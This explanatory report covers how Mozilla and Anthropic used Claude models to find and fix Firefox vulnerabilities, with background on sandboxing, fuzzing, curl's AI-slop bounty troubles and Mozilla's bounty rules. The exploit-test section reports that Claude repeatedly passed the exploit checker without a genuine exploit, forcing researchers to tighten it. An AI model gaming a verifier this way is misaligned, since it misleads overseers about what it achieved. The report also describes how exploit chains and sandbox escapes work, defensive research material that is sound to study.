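# How Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 security flaws in Firefox

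## How Firefox is protected and how its flaws were found before 2026

On 21 April 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that its engineers had found with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something it should not. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote in the announcement, *The zero-days are numbered*, that a single such bug in a well-defended program would have been cause for a red alert in 2025.

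### Content processes and the parent process

Attackers target browsers because a browser has to process scripts, fonts, images and video from strangers on the same machine that holds the user's passwords and files. Firefox has hundreds of millions of users, according to Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026), so an attack that works on one of them can work on many others.

Firefox started out as a single process, with all its code sharing the same memory and permissions, so a bug anywhere put everything at risk. According to Mozilla's *Gecko Processes*, engineers first moved plugins such as Flash into a separate process, then did the same with web content, and later, on some systems, with graphics, media decoding and networking.

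Firefox handles a website's HTML and JavaScript in a content process, separate from the parent process, which runs the browser's own windows and menus, keeps the user's profile, and starts the other processes. The parent process has the same access to files and devices as the user. Firefox puts each content process in a sandbox, where the operating system blocks access to nearly everything the process does not need. According to Mozilla's *Security/Sandbox/Process model*, a content process for ordinary web pages cannot start other programs and can access the file system only in a few cases, such as reading Firefox's own program files. On desktop computers, each site also gets its own content process, so a hostile page does not share memory with the user's banking site.

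The parent process has no sandbox, so its safety depends on never running untrusted code. According to Mozilla's *Process Model*, Firefox enforces this by crashing if anything tries to load web content in the parent process.

A page may still have good reason to store data or print. To do so, the content process sends the parent a request through a message system called inter-process communication, or IPC. The parent checks the request and either carries it out or refuses. If those checks are poor, the sandbox gives little protection, because the content process can get the parent to do what the sandbox forbids. Firefox's threat models therefore often treat the content process as already compromised and under an attacker's control, as Mozilla's *Effectively Fuzzing the IPC Layer in Firefox* (2021) explains.

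A flaw from June 2019 shows how such a check can fail. The parent process did not check the contents of a message named Prompt:Open closely enough. A compromised content process could use that message to make the unsandboxed parent open web content chosen by the attacker. Mozilla (2019) noted that an attacker would need other vulnerabilities as well to run code on the user's computer.

### One attack, from web page to computer

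In October 2024, researchers at the security company ESET found a web server hosting an exploit for Firefox. An exploit is working code that uses one or more bugs to take control of a program. This one belonged to RomCom, a Russia-aligned group that carries out both espionage and ordinary cybercrime. ESET's *RomCom exploits Firefox and Windows zero days in the wild* describes the exploit from start to finish.

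The victim opened a fake website, which forwarded the browser to the attackers' server. A script there exploited a bug in Firefox's animation code. While Firefox went through its list of the page's animations, the script destroyed some of them, and Firefox kept using the memory where one had been. The attackers had by then filled that memory with other data. This let them run their own machine code inside the content process.

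The sandbox still kept RomCom's code away from the victim's files, so the group needed another bug, and it had one in Windows. The code in the content process called a part of the Windows Task Scheduler that Microsoft should have closed to a process with so few rights, and used it to start a program outside the sandbox. That program downloaded RomCom's backdoor, which gave the group lasting access to the computer. The victim only had to open a page. Mozilla released a fix for the Firefox bug within 25 hours of hearing about it, and Microsoft's fix for the Windows bug followed on 12 November.

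Engineers call the step out of the content process a sandbox escape. RomCom escaped by attacking the operating system directly. An attacker can instead go through IPC and exploit a bug in the parent process. Mozilla's *Snapshots for IPC Fuzzing* (2024) explains that this route has become more attractive because Mozilla has severely cut down the parts of the operating system that a content process can reach. Either way, the attacker usually needs at least two bugs. Operating systems also load programs at unpredictable addresses, so an attacker may need another bug to learn where things are in memory.

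Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers attack well-known software for prize money, provides some evidence that the sandbox makes a difference. In May 2025 two entrants took over a Firefox content process but neither escaped the sandbox, as contestants in earlier years had. Mozilla's *Firefox Security Response to pwn2own 2025* (2025) credits recent changes to the sandbox, citing what it calls verbal confirmation. Two entries are a small sample, however, and RomCom had escaped the sandbox only seven months earlier, though through a Windows flaw that Mozilla could not have fixed itself.

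### The JIT compiler and RLBox

RomCom's script ran its machine code with the help of Firefox's just-in-time compiler, or JIT. JavaScript reaches the browser as text, which Firefox at first interprets step by step. When a function runs often enough, the JIT translates it into machine code, which is far faster. Part of the speed comes from leaving out checks that look unnecessary, such as a check that a value is still a number when it has been one every time so far. If the compiler leaves out a check that was needed, a script can reach memory that should be closed to it. The JIT is also useful to an attacker who has already corrupted memory by some other means, because it produces new machine code while the page is running. Even so, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* points out that a JIT bug by itself gives an attacker only the sandboxed process of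 one site.

Firefox contains many small libraries written by outsiders, such as Hunspell for checking spelling, Expat for reading XML, Graphite and Woff2 for handling fonts, and Ogg for unpacking media files. Giving each library its own process would use up memory, and engineers would have to rework the surrounding code to wait for responses from another process. Holley's *WebAssembly and Back Again* (Mozilla, 2021) describes an alternative, RLBox, which isolates a library inside the process that uses it. Mozilla developed RLBox with researchers at the University of California San Diego and the University of Texas.

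Mozilla's build system first compiles the library into WebAssembly, a code format meant for running untrusted programs in browsers. It then translates the WebAssembly back into C and compiles that into ordinary machine code along with the rest of Firefox. These steps prevent the library from jumping to unexpected places in the rest of the program and from reading or writing memory outside its own region. Slides for *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer*, the research behind RLBox, show the memory rule as a check before each access that stops the program if the address lies outside the library's region.

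Firefox is still exposed where it receives results from the library, because a compromised library could return a malicious value, such as a false length for a piece of text. RLBox marks everything the library returns as tainted, and the programmer has to check a value before the rest of Firefox may use it. Mozilla pays researchers who get past RLBox even if they have no bug in the library to start from. Some components do not suit the method because they share too much memory with the rest of the browser or because even a modest loss of speed would be unacceptable.

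### Memory bugs, Rust and the old C++

Much of Firefox is written in C++, which leaves the programmer to keep track of memory. RomCom's animation bug was a use-after-free, meaning the program kept using a piece of memory after releasing it. An out-of-bounds access reads or writes past the edge of a block of memory, as when code fetches the twelfth item from a list of ten. In a race condition, the outcome depends on the timing of two simultaneous tasks. For example, one thread confirms that an object exists, but another deletes it before the first can use it. An integer overflow happens when a number becomes too large for the space set aside for it. A 16-bit counter at 65,535 returns to 0 when the program adds one, and the program may then reserve far too little memory for the data it is about to store. One of these bugs often leads to another. In these examples, the overflow leads to an out-of-bounds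 write, and the race leads to a use-after-free.

Rust, a programming language Mozilla helped create, prevents most of these problems. Its compiler rejects ordinary code that would use released memory or let two threads change the same data without coordination, and a running Rust program stops if it tries to read or write past the end of a list. Arithmetic can still overflow, but the program will normally catch the bad memory access that would have followed. Rust does not prevent logic errors. A parent process written in Rust could still accept a message it should have rejected, as Firefox did with Prompt:Open.

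Mozilla has rewritten parts of Firefox in Rust, but much of the browser is still written in C++. In *On the Right Fix, and Why the Bugzilla Breach Made Me Proud*, Holley (2016) observed that eliminating memory hazards completely would mean rewriting everything in a language like Rust, which would not happen overnight. In April 2026, Mozilla still could not stop all other work to replace decades of C++, particularly since Rust would remove only some kinds of vulnerability.

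Sometimes engineers can remove a whole class of bug without switching programming languages. Between October 2013 and October 2014, Holley and colleagues ran a project against "confused deputy" bugs, in which an attacker tricks privileged browser code into using its powers on the attacker's behalf. Their hundreds of patches made the safe behaviour the default. In summer 2015, Mozilla discovered that an intruder had got into Bugzilla, its bug tracker, and searched the confidential reports for this kind of bug. The released version of Firefox already had fixes for more than 80% of the high-severity bugs the intruder found.

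### Fuzzing

Mozilla had to find the remaining memory bugs one at a time, and it did much of this by fuzzing. A fuzzer feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes and other failures. Nobody has to specify the correct output, because a crash is a bug whatever the input was. Ruderman's *Fuzzing at Mozilla* described an early example, jsfunfuzz, a 4,000-line program that wrote random JavaScript and ran it through Firefox's JavaScript engine. To test the JIT compiler, Mozilla runs the same random program with the compiler on and with it off, and looks for any difference in the result.

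Memory errors often do no visible damage, so a fuzzer on its own would miss many of them. AddressSanitizer is a build option that detects such errors. According to Mozilla's documentation, it uses "compile-time instrumentation to check all reads and writes" while the program runs, and it replaces the standard functions that allocate and free memory. It also holds on to freed memory for a while, so that a use-after-free triggers a report instead of silently accessing new data. This takes a lot of memory, and Mozilla recommended at least 16 GB of RAM for people willing to browse the web with such a build. Mozilla's *Fuzzing* reports that AddressSanitizer and similar tools had found more than 1,000 bugs.

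Mozilla (2021) described how it turns crashes into bug reports that developers can use. Many copies of the browser run in parallel on generated test cases, which are files or programs meant to trigger bugs. Software discards crashes that resemble ones already recorded. A fuzzer's test case can be thousands of lines long, so other software repeatedly deletes pieces and reruns it until little remains beyond what causes the crash. An engineer reviews the result and files the bug report. Another tool then searches the code's history for the change that introduced the bug. In 2026, Mozilla built its AI bug-finding system on top of these tools.

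Mozilla's fuzzer Domino takes the formal descriptions of the functions that browsers offer to scripts and uses them as a grammar for generating test cases. In three years it found more than 850 bugs, of which 116 received a security rating, according to Mozilla's *Fuzzing Firefox with WebIDL* (2020); a year later its total had passed 1,100. Fratric (2017), of Google's security research team Project Zero, also fuzzed the five leading browsers, with about 100 million runs each. He judged the cost to be well within a determined attacker's means, which meant that attackers could also find whatever a fuzzer found easily.

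Fuzzing tends to miss certain kinds of bugs. Many file formats carry a checksum, a number computed from the rest of the file. A fuzzer that alters the file at random will almost never produce a matching checksum, so the program rejects the file before running the code engineers want to test. Engineers have to switch the checksum off by hand. Bugs that depend on the timing of several threads may appear once and not return, and developers never fix some of the bugs they cannot reproduce. A fuzzer also needs a signal that something has gone wrong, and nothing crashes when the parent process grants a request it should have refused.

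IPC has nearly all of these difficulties, and it is where sandbox escapes occur. A content process may have to exchange several messages with the parent before it reaches the code that contains a bug. When Mozilla's engineers tried to test the parent's side in isolation, they found some real security bugs and even more false crashes, caused by setup steps the test had skipped. Testing the full browser avoids those false crashes, but a wrong message can force a slow restart. Mozilla therefore developed snapshot fuzzing, which saves the state of the running browser, tries an input, and then restores that state. A prototype produced its first results in 2021, and by 2024 Mozilla was using the method routinely. It helped, but in 2026 Mozilla still described sandbox escapes as notoriously hard to find by fuzzing.

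### Readers, bounties and contests

To find bugs that fuzzers missed, people read the source code and reasoned about it. In March 2025, after attackers had used a sandbox escape against Google's Chrome, Firefox developers looked for the same pattern in their own IPC code and found it. A compromised child process on Windows could get the parent process to return a handle, a kind of token for using a system resource, that carried more power than intended. Mozilla (2025) rated the flaw critical. Without a hint like the Chrome attack, a skilled reader may spend months on a single bug, and few people have the skill.

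Mozilla has long paid outsiders to find security flaws in Firefox. Its bounty programme grew out of one at Netscape, the company whose browser preceded Firefox, and Mozilla calls it the longest-running in the world. The programme pays researchers who report a qualifying security bug or a way around one of Firefox's defences. Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, pays for working attacks. Candid.Technology reported that the two Firefox exploits at the May 2025 contest earned $50,000 each. Both relied on out-of-bounds bugs in the JavaScript engine, and neither escaped the sandbox.

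Together, these methods produced 20 to 30 Firefox security fixes in a typical month of 2025. Nobody could tell from that figure how many bugs were left, because it may have reflected the number of bugs in the code or only the number of capable people looking for them.

### What "zero-day" means

The security writer Bruce Schneier titled a post *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), and a reader soon objected in the comments that most of the bugs were not zero-days. In the strict sense, a zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers are already using, or that has become public, before the maker has a fix. RomCom's two bugs were zero-days in this sense. Mozilla reserves its highest severity rating for bugs that are public or that it knows attackers have used, and it gave that rating to none of the 271. An attacker may already have found a few of them without Mozilla knowing.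 People in the trade also use "zero-day" more loosely, for any vulnerability that the maker does not yet know about, and Schneier's headline is defensible on that reading.

Mozilla generally does not write an exploit to see whether a bug is usable. It assumes that the kinds of memory error AddressSanitizer reports can be exploited with enough effort, and spends the time finding and fixing more of them. The public record consists of CVEs, which are identifiers such as CVE-2024-9680 for the animation bug that RomCom used. One CVE can cover a single flaw or, where Mozilla's own staff found the bugs, more than a hundred.

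## Why maintainers distrusted AI-written bug reports

Few people can find security flaws by reading a large program's source code, so many hoped that language models could do this. By late 2023 people were pasting code from well-known projects into chatbots, asking them to find a vulnerability, and sending the answers to the projects' maintainers, the developers who look after the code. The answers read well but were often wrong, and maintainers called them "slop". Mozilla describes the burden as asymmetric because anyone can prompt a model to find a "problem" with little effort, but a developer needs time and expertise to show that the problem does not exist.

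### The first false reports at curl

The curl project, which makes a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, has documented this in unusual detail. In April 2019 it began paying for vulnerability reports through HackerOne, a company that runs such bounty programmes. In a January 2024 post, *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, counted 415 reports up to then. The team had confirmed 64 as security problems, and another 77 mostly described ordinary bugs. The other two thirds were neither, but Stenberg had never minded them much because he could recognise a bad report quickly.

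AI made bad reports harder to recognise. On 28 December 2023 a HackerOne user with a decent record reported a buffer overflow, a write past the end of a block of memory, in curl's WebSocket code. The report was detailed and in good English, and it included a proposed fix. Within nineteen minutes Stenberg had read the code three times without finding the overflow, so he asked the user where it was. The user answered his further questions with more invented details, and Stenberg closed the report that afternoon.

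One commenter on the post thought the model had flagged a call to strcpy, a C function that copies text without checking that it fits. The commenter argued that the surrounding code made the copy safe and that the model had not worked through it. A person searching for risky function names could have made the same mistake, but probably would not have written such a convincing report.

### What a false report costs

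The time a project spends per real bug is the time it spends per report divided by the share of reports that are real. Suppose a project spends two hours on each report. If 5% of reports describe real bugs, it spends 40 hours for every real bug it learns about. If 90% do, it spends about 2.2 hours.

In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) wrote in July 2025 that only about 5% of that year's submissions to curl were genuine vulnerabilities. Each report took three or four members of the seven-person security team between half an hour and three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report, or 30 to 240 per genuine vulnerability. Some of the team had only about three hours a week for curl, and eight reports had arrived in the week before he wrote. Security reports also take priority over other work, so false ones delayed work on ordinary bugs.

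A reporter had much less to lose. By then, curl had paid more than $90,000 for 81 vulnerabilities, an average of about $1,100. Even a one-in-a-hundred chance of that average payment is worth $11, more than a prompt costs. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation after a bad report, but the user can open a new account. Stenberg considered charging a fee that curl would refund for a proper report, but thought this would be hostile for an open project and difficult to run. Many reporters also seemed to believe they were helping, so greed was not the only motive.

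AI was probably only part of the cause of the decline. Stenberg identified about 20% of the 2025 submissions as AI slop. If the other 80% had been as good as the reports before 2024, of which about 15% were genuine, the overall rate would have been about 12% instead of 5%, so those submissions had become worse too. Stenberg called some of them "human slop", though he often suspected that AI had written those as well.

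### How curl ended its bounty

Curl tried several defences before it stopped offering rewards. In a May 2025 post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Stenberg announced that every reporter would have to say whether they had used AI, and that anyone who sent slop would be banned at once. "We are effectively being DDoSed," he wrote, comparing the reports to an attack that floods a server with traffic. He added that curl had not yet received a valid security report made with AI help.

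Neither measure worked for long. Stenberg said in a talk covered by LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, that people admitted to using AI in only the first three or four reports. Banned users came back under new names. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

In January 2026 the curl team received seven reports within sixteen hours and found no vulnerability in any of them. It's FOSS (2026), a Linux news site, reported that curl had already received twenty submissions that year. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the programme would stop on 31 January. He told the trade publication The Stack that it had brought in about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000. Although the programme worked, curl closed it because the team no longer had time to read the reports it attracted.

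It is hard to tell whether ending rewards solved the problem. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, wrote on 25 February that the flood of bad reports had largely stopped, but curl had moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, and he thought the move might explain part of the drop. Curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. Reports soon came in at about twice the 2025 rate, but now they were mostly good. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, put the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at 15 to 16%, about the same as before the slop, and many more of the remaining reports described real bugs. When someone asked what curl had done differently, Stenberg answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Developers from other projects, including Firefox, told him they saw the same trend in their reports.

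Better reports strained maintainers in a different way. By May 2026 curl was receiving more than one a day, and in *The pressure*, Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg as saying that his wife had become concerned about his working hours. Most reports deserved an answer by then, so rejecting bad ones faster would not have helped much.

### Mozilla's trials with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5

LWN's account of Stenberg's talk blames people more than AI. Careless reporters certainly made things worse, but Mozilla's experience suggests that careful ones would have struggled too. Over several years, its engineers experimented with using models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 to analyse high-risk Firefox code statically, which means reading the code without running it. Mozilla saw some promise in the results, but the high rate of false positives made the method impractical to scale.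 Its account does not give the rate.

A safe line of code can easily look dangerous, because what makes it safe may be elsewhere in the program. Suppose a function copies data into a 64-byte block of memory without checking the data's length. If every part of the program that calls this function first rejects anything longer than 64 bytes, there is no bug. To know this, a model has to find every caller and follow each one correctly. If it misses a check, it will report an overflow that cannot happen, and its explanation may be worded as confidently as one for a real overflow.

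Engineers then have to do the tracing themselves. Running a model over ten times as much code takes little more than extra computer time, but it produces roughly ten times as many claims for the same engineers to check. Fuzzing avoided this problem because a fuzzer reports a crash that has already happened and gives engineers the input that caused it.

### Requiring a test case

Maintainers can likewise accept an AI report only if it comes with a test case that triggers the bug. For a memory bug in Firefox, the reporter supplies a web page or script, and Mozilla opens it in a build with AddressSanitizer to see whether the error occurs, so nobody has to judge the reporter's prose or reputation. In the example of the 64-byte block, no page could trigger the overflow, so the reporter would have no test case to send.

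The work of refuting a false claim thus moves from the maintainer to the person or program that made it. In the invented example with 5% real bugs, suppose a machine tests all 100 reports and discards the 95 false ones. Developers then spend two hours on each of the other five, so developer time per real bug falls from 40 hours to two, though the tests take some computer time. This works even if the model becomes no more accurate. A model that can run programs can test its own reports and discard the false ones before anyone sees them, as Mozilla's later system does.

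In early 2026, Anthropic's researchers sent Mozilla bugs that Claude had found. In a March post, *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team*, Mozilla acknowledged that scepticism towards AI-assisted reports "is earned". But it had taken these reports seriously because each came with a minimal test case that its security team could quickly reproduce.

A test case can still be misleading, because it may work only if someone has changed a setting that ordinary users never touch. This was the main cause of the fewer than 15 false positives that a Mozilla engineer later described to Help Net Security in *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*. Requiring a test case can also exclude some real bugs that fuzzers miss, such as races that nobody can repeat on demand. For a permissions flaw, the reporter has to show the forbidden action happening.

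A working test case doesn't prove that a bug matters for security either. In November 2026, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from an Anthropic scanning service, with code to reproduce them. Stenberg reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team accepted five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the fix proposed for the remaining one would have created the flaw it described. Curl had recently raised its bar for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, which partly explains why the team accepted so few. Still, 41 of the 45 reports identified something to fix, a far higher share than among the slop reports of 2025.

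### Mozilla's bounty rules of March 2026

On 13 March 2026 Mozilla began requiring researchers to supply a simple, reproducible test case, such as one that fails in an AddressSanitizer build, to receive any reward from the Firefox bounty programme. The earlier policy had distinguished high-quality reports from those that gave only enough information to reveal a new vulnerability. Mozilla now places reports without credible evidence much lower in its queue.

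The March announcement did not mention AI, but Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026) linked the changes to the growing number of AI-assisted reports. By November the rules in Mozilla's *Client Bug Bounty Program* also asked for either a crash trace or an explanation of the cause, but still did not require an exploit. They offered up to $20,000 for a sandbox escape and up to $3,000 for most other high-severity bugs. Under its *Security Bug Bounty Program*, Mozilla may disable the bug tracker account of someone who files too many invalid bugs, and may pay that person less for valid ones.

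The other main change concerned bugs that Mozilla would have found anyway. Duplicate reports had increased, and some researchers had reported bugs before Mozilla's internal tools found them. Mozilla can therefore refuse to pay for a bug if its own automated methods, such as fuzzers, find it within seven days of the outside report. It makes an exception when its own work on the bug has stalled and the outside report makes a fix possible. It also wants to reward significant help, such as a reliable test case that Mozilla lacked.

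An older version of the rules, also titled *Security Bug Bounty Program*, had a seven-day period that began when the flawed code entered Firefox's main repository. That rule mainly stopped people from claiming rewards for mistakes in new code that Mozilla was about to catch. The current wording also covers new detection methods that Mozilla already uses, which can find flaws in code of any age. As those methods improve, outsiders can expect to lose more rewards. Mozilla acknowledged that the change might affect more reports, but argued that it would steer researchers towards original work.

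Mozilla's staff disagreed about how much further to go. *Bug Bounty Policy Changes* (tomrittervg, 2026), a contributor's draft from June, proposed halving the rewards for memory corruption bugs because new techniques had made them easier to find. It also warned that long comments, "typically AI-generated", would reduce a report's value. A reviewer, dveditz, worried that the cut would put people off looking for bugs at all. He wanted to keep full payment for reporters whose test case showed that an attacker could control the corrupted memory. Plain AddressSanitizer reports did not bother him much, but he wanted to discourage "the fluffy AI crap" that left Mozilla's staff to work out what the reporter meant.

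## February and March 2026: the first scan with Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's bug reports to Mozilla in early 2026 grew out of its need for a harder test of its own models. Its Frontier Red Team studies, among other things, how good those models are at hacking. In late 2025 the team noticed that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve nearly every task in CyberGym, a set of problems that require a model to reproduce known vulnerabilities, so they would learn little from running the next model on it. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* how they built a harder test from old Firefox CVEs.

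The team chose Firefox because it is complex and people had already searched it thoroughly. Logan Graham, its leader, told the news site Axios that finding serious new bugs in such a program would be a sign of where AI's abilities were heading (*Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI*, 2026).

### From old bugs to new ones

Claude's first task was to find known security flaws (CVEs) in old versions of Firefox. Opus 4.6 reproduced a high percentage of them, which surprised the team, although the team didn't publish a figure. Some of those CVEs may have been in the model's training data, so Claude could have been recalling them instead of working them out. The team therefore asked Claude to find unreported bugs in the current version of Firefox.

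The scan started with the JavaScript engine, which developers can study and run separately from the rest of the browser. The engine also runs scripts from every site a user visits, so attackers can easily reach a flaw in it.

After twenty minutes Claude reported a use-after-free. One researcher reproduced it on a separate virtual machine with the latest Firefox release, and two colleagues checked it again. The team filed a report in Bugzilla with a description of the flaw and a proposed fix that Claude had written and the researchers had tested. By then, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the engine, each in a different way.

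### Agreeing to send everything

Mozilla's engineers replied quickly that the first bug was serious and asked for a call. "What else do you have? Send us more," Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said in a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *How Anthropic's Claude Helped Mozilla Improve Firefox's Security*. The two teams compared their ways of working, and Anthropic shared a few more bugs that it had checked by hand. Mozilla then asked Anthropic to send all its findings in bulk without validating each one, even if it wasn't confident that a crash mattered for security.

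This was an unusual request at a time when curl was ending its bounty because it could not keep up with bad reports. Mozilla could make it because the findings came with test cases. Its fuzzers had produced crashes for years, and it already had software and staff to sort them. Its engineers could also judge better than Anthropic's which crashes were dangerous. Ben Asher and colleagues acknowledged that outsiders can easily miss something about a program that makes an apparent vulnerability harmless. Mozilla showed them how it assessed the reports, and they adjusted their search to send only the kinds of test case Mozilla wanted.

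Anthropic extended the scan from the JavaScript engine to other parts of the browser. It eventually scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files and sent Mozilla 112 separate reports. Axios reported that these arrived over two weeks, or about eight a day. In 2025, curl's security team had struggled with an average of about two reports a week, hardly any of which were genuine.

Even good reports took a lot of work. Grinstead told Axios that Mozilla had to "mobilize as sort of an incident response", with several engineering teams confirming the bugs and writing fixes. Many open-source projects have only a few maintainers and could not do the same, so an agreement to send all the reports at once would suit few of them.

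Accounts differ on when the two weeks fell. The Hacker News (2026) and the Wall Street Journal put them in January, but an Anthropic chart lists the vulnerabilities under February, and Mozilla recalled receiving the first batch that month. The scan may have begun in January and the reports arrived in February. Either way, Mozilla had only a few weeks to prepare fixes for Firefox 148, which it released on 24 February.

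### What made the reports usable

Mozilla's engineers told Anthropic that they came to trust the reports because they included minimal test cases, detailed proofs of concept and candidate patches. A proof of concept shows that a flaw is real, and a candidate patch is a suggested code change to fix it.

The test cases let Mozilla confirm each bug quickly, and its developers began adding fixes to Firefox within hours, according to *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*.

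A crash does not always show where the mistake is. In a use-after-free, the program fails when it uses the released memory, but the mistake may be in distant code that released the memory too early. A written explanation gives the engineer a place to start, and a candidate patch lets the engineer test the explanation. If the patch stops the crash, the explanation is probably at least close to correct.

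Mozilla nevertheless wrote its own fixes. A patch can stop a crash without fixing the underlying mistake, or it can break something else. Ben Asher and colleagues recommended that an AI system that writes patches check for both problems by trying to trigger the original bug again and running the program's ordinary tests. They could not promise that a patch that passed would be good enough to accept, and advised maintainers to review it as strictly as any other patch from an outsider.

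In the researchers' experience, Claude worked best when it could check its own work with a trusted tool, which they call a task verifier. In a search for memory bugs, the tool can be as simple as a program that runs the model's test case and reports whether it caused a crash. If there is no crash, the model can revise its idea and try again. The researchers say such tools helped find the Firefox vulnerabilities, but they did not publish the instructions they gave Claude or say how many of its ideas failed.

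### The 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox 148

Mozilla judged 22 of the 112 reports to be security vulnerabilities and gave each its own CVE. It rated 14 of them high severity, seven moderate and one low. A high rating means an attacker could trigger the bug during the victim's normal browsing, such as a visit to a web page, while a moderate rating means the victim would have to do something unusual and complicated. Mozilla's (2026) security advisory for Firefox 148 lists the affected component for each bug.

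| Part of Firefox | High | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript engine, including WebAssembly | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Page structure and HTML | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Audio and video | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Stored website data | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Graphics | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Networking | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Thirteen of the 22 were use-after-frees. The others included an integer overflow, two errors in checking memory boundaries, and two ways around existing protections. The same advisory lists five sandbox escapes, all reported by two other researchers. None of Claude's bugs carries that label, perhaps partly because Anthropic looked first at the JavaScript engine, which runs a website's scripts inside the content process. Grinstead told Axios that an attacker would have had to combine the flaws with others, and that even one high-severity vulnerability "is not enough to hack Firefox".

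How Claude's total compares with 2025 depends on how bugs are counted. According to the Wall Street Journal, Mozilla fixed 73 high-severity or critical bugs that year, or about six a month. Claude found 14 in two weeks, equal to 19% of the year's total. Anthropic also pointed out that Claude's 22 vulnerabilities exceeded the number reported from all sources in any single month of 2025. That comparison probably leaves out many bugs that Mozilla's own staff found, because Mozilla groups those under shared CVEs. Counted individually, Mozilla's security fixes came to 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, so by this measure Claude found about a month's worth.

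Most of the other 90 reports also described real defects, though not ones that endangered users, and Mozilla had fixed most of them by early March. Many were assertion failures. An assertion is a check in the code for something programmers believe must always be true at that point, such as that a list is not empty. If the check fails, a test version of the program stops. Fuzzers often find such failures, and some of Claude's findings overlapped with theirs. But Claude also found types of logic error that the fuzzers had missed, according to *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*, which does not describe them further.

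A few of the bugs Anthropic reported took longer to fix. In May, Mozilla mentioned three more CVEs for flaws that the Frontier Red Team had sent it a couple of months earlier.

### The exploit test

Anthropic also tested whether Opus 4.6 could use such bugs in an attack, by giving it the vulnerabilities Anthropic had sent to Mozilla and asking for exploits. An exploit succeeded if it read a secret file on the target system and wrote a copy elsewhere, which the target program was designed to prevent. A separate program checked the result. In *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report that they had to make this checker stricter several times because Claude kept finding ways to pass without a genuine exploit.

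The team ran the test about 350 times, with different hints about which code to examine, and spent about $4,000. Claude succeeded twice, so each exploit cost about $2,000. The team estimated that finding a vulnerability cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one.

Both exploits worked only under artificial conditions. Claude attacked a program that runs Firefox's JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser. The program resembles a content process with no sandbox, and the team had deliberately left out some other browser defences. In ordinary Firefox, the sandbox would have contained both attacks.

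The team repeated the test with five other Claude models, including Opus 4.5 and the newer Sonnet 4.6, and all of them failed. The researchers did not know why Opus 4.6 did better, but suspected that it was more persistent and better at programming. They also could not fully explain why it exploited CVE-2026-2796 and not the other bugs. That flaw may have been easier to exploit.

These results could overstate or understate the model's ability. It received bugs already known to crash the program, hints, and a target without a sandbox, help that an attacker starting from nothing would lack. But it had to write the exploit itself, and a skilled attacker working with it might have got further. Ben Asher and colleagues therefore treated the two successes as a minimum for what Opus 4.6 could do.

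They concluded that defenders had the advantage for the moment, because Claude was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, but they did not expect this to last long. By October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five attack chains built with an unreleased model, including one against Chrome and one against Safari.

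### Mozilla begins its own search

Mozilla and Anthropic announced their collaboration on 6 March. By then Mozilla had begun using AI in its own security work. *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* compares the moment to the early days of fuzzing, when a new method suddenly exposed bugs that had been in programs for years, and predicts a "substantial backlog" of such bugs across widely used software. If that was right, Mozilla had good reason to look for them itself rather than wait for more outside reports. Opus 4.6 was publicly available, so attackers could use it to search the same open-source code.

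After fixing the first bugs Anthropic reported, Mozilla built its own harness, a program that gives a model instructions and tools and runs it in a loop. Mozilla started with small experiments in which Opus 4.6 looked for sandbox escapes, which fuzzers rarely find and which were missing from Anthropic's 22 reported bugs. Mozilla wrote that even this model found an "impressive amount" of previously unknown vulnerabilities, and that some required complex reasoning about how Firefox's processes work together.

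Mozilla's security fixes rose to between 60 and 70 a month in February and March. The 22 flaws Anthropic found account for only part of the increase in February and very little of it in March. Mozilla's own search probably contributed, but outsiders were also sending more reports. Mozilla has not published a breakdown for those two months.

In a newsletter on 14 April, a week before it announced the 271 bugs, Mozilla reported finding dozens of additional vulnerabilities and fixing them in later Firefox updates. It did not give an exact number or name the model. Claude Mythos Preview may have found some of these bugs, because Mozilla had started to ship fixes for that model's findings in Firefox 149.0.2, before version 150.

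## How Mozilla's own bug-finding system works

In earlier trials, Mozilla asked GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to judge code by reading it. After Anthropic's first reports, Mozilla built a harness that also lets the model run the code, so the model can test a suspected bug before reporting it to an engineer. The harness uses Mozilla's existing fuzzing tools, which could already open a test case in a special build of Firefox and recognise a crash.

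### The instruction and the tools

The central instruction is short. It tells the model that a certain part of the code has a bug and asks it to find the bug and build a test case. Mozilla has added a lot of software around this instruction but reports that the core has stayed the same.

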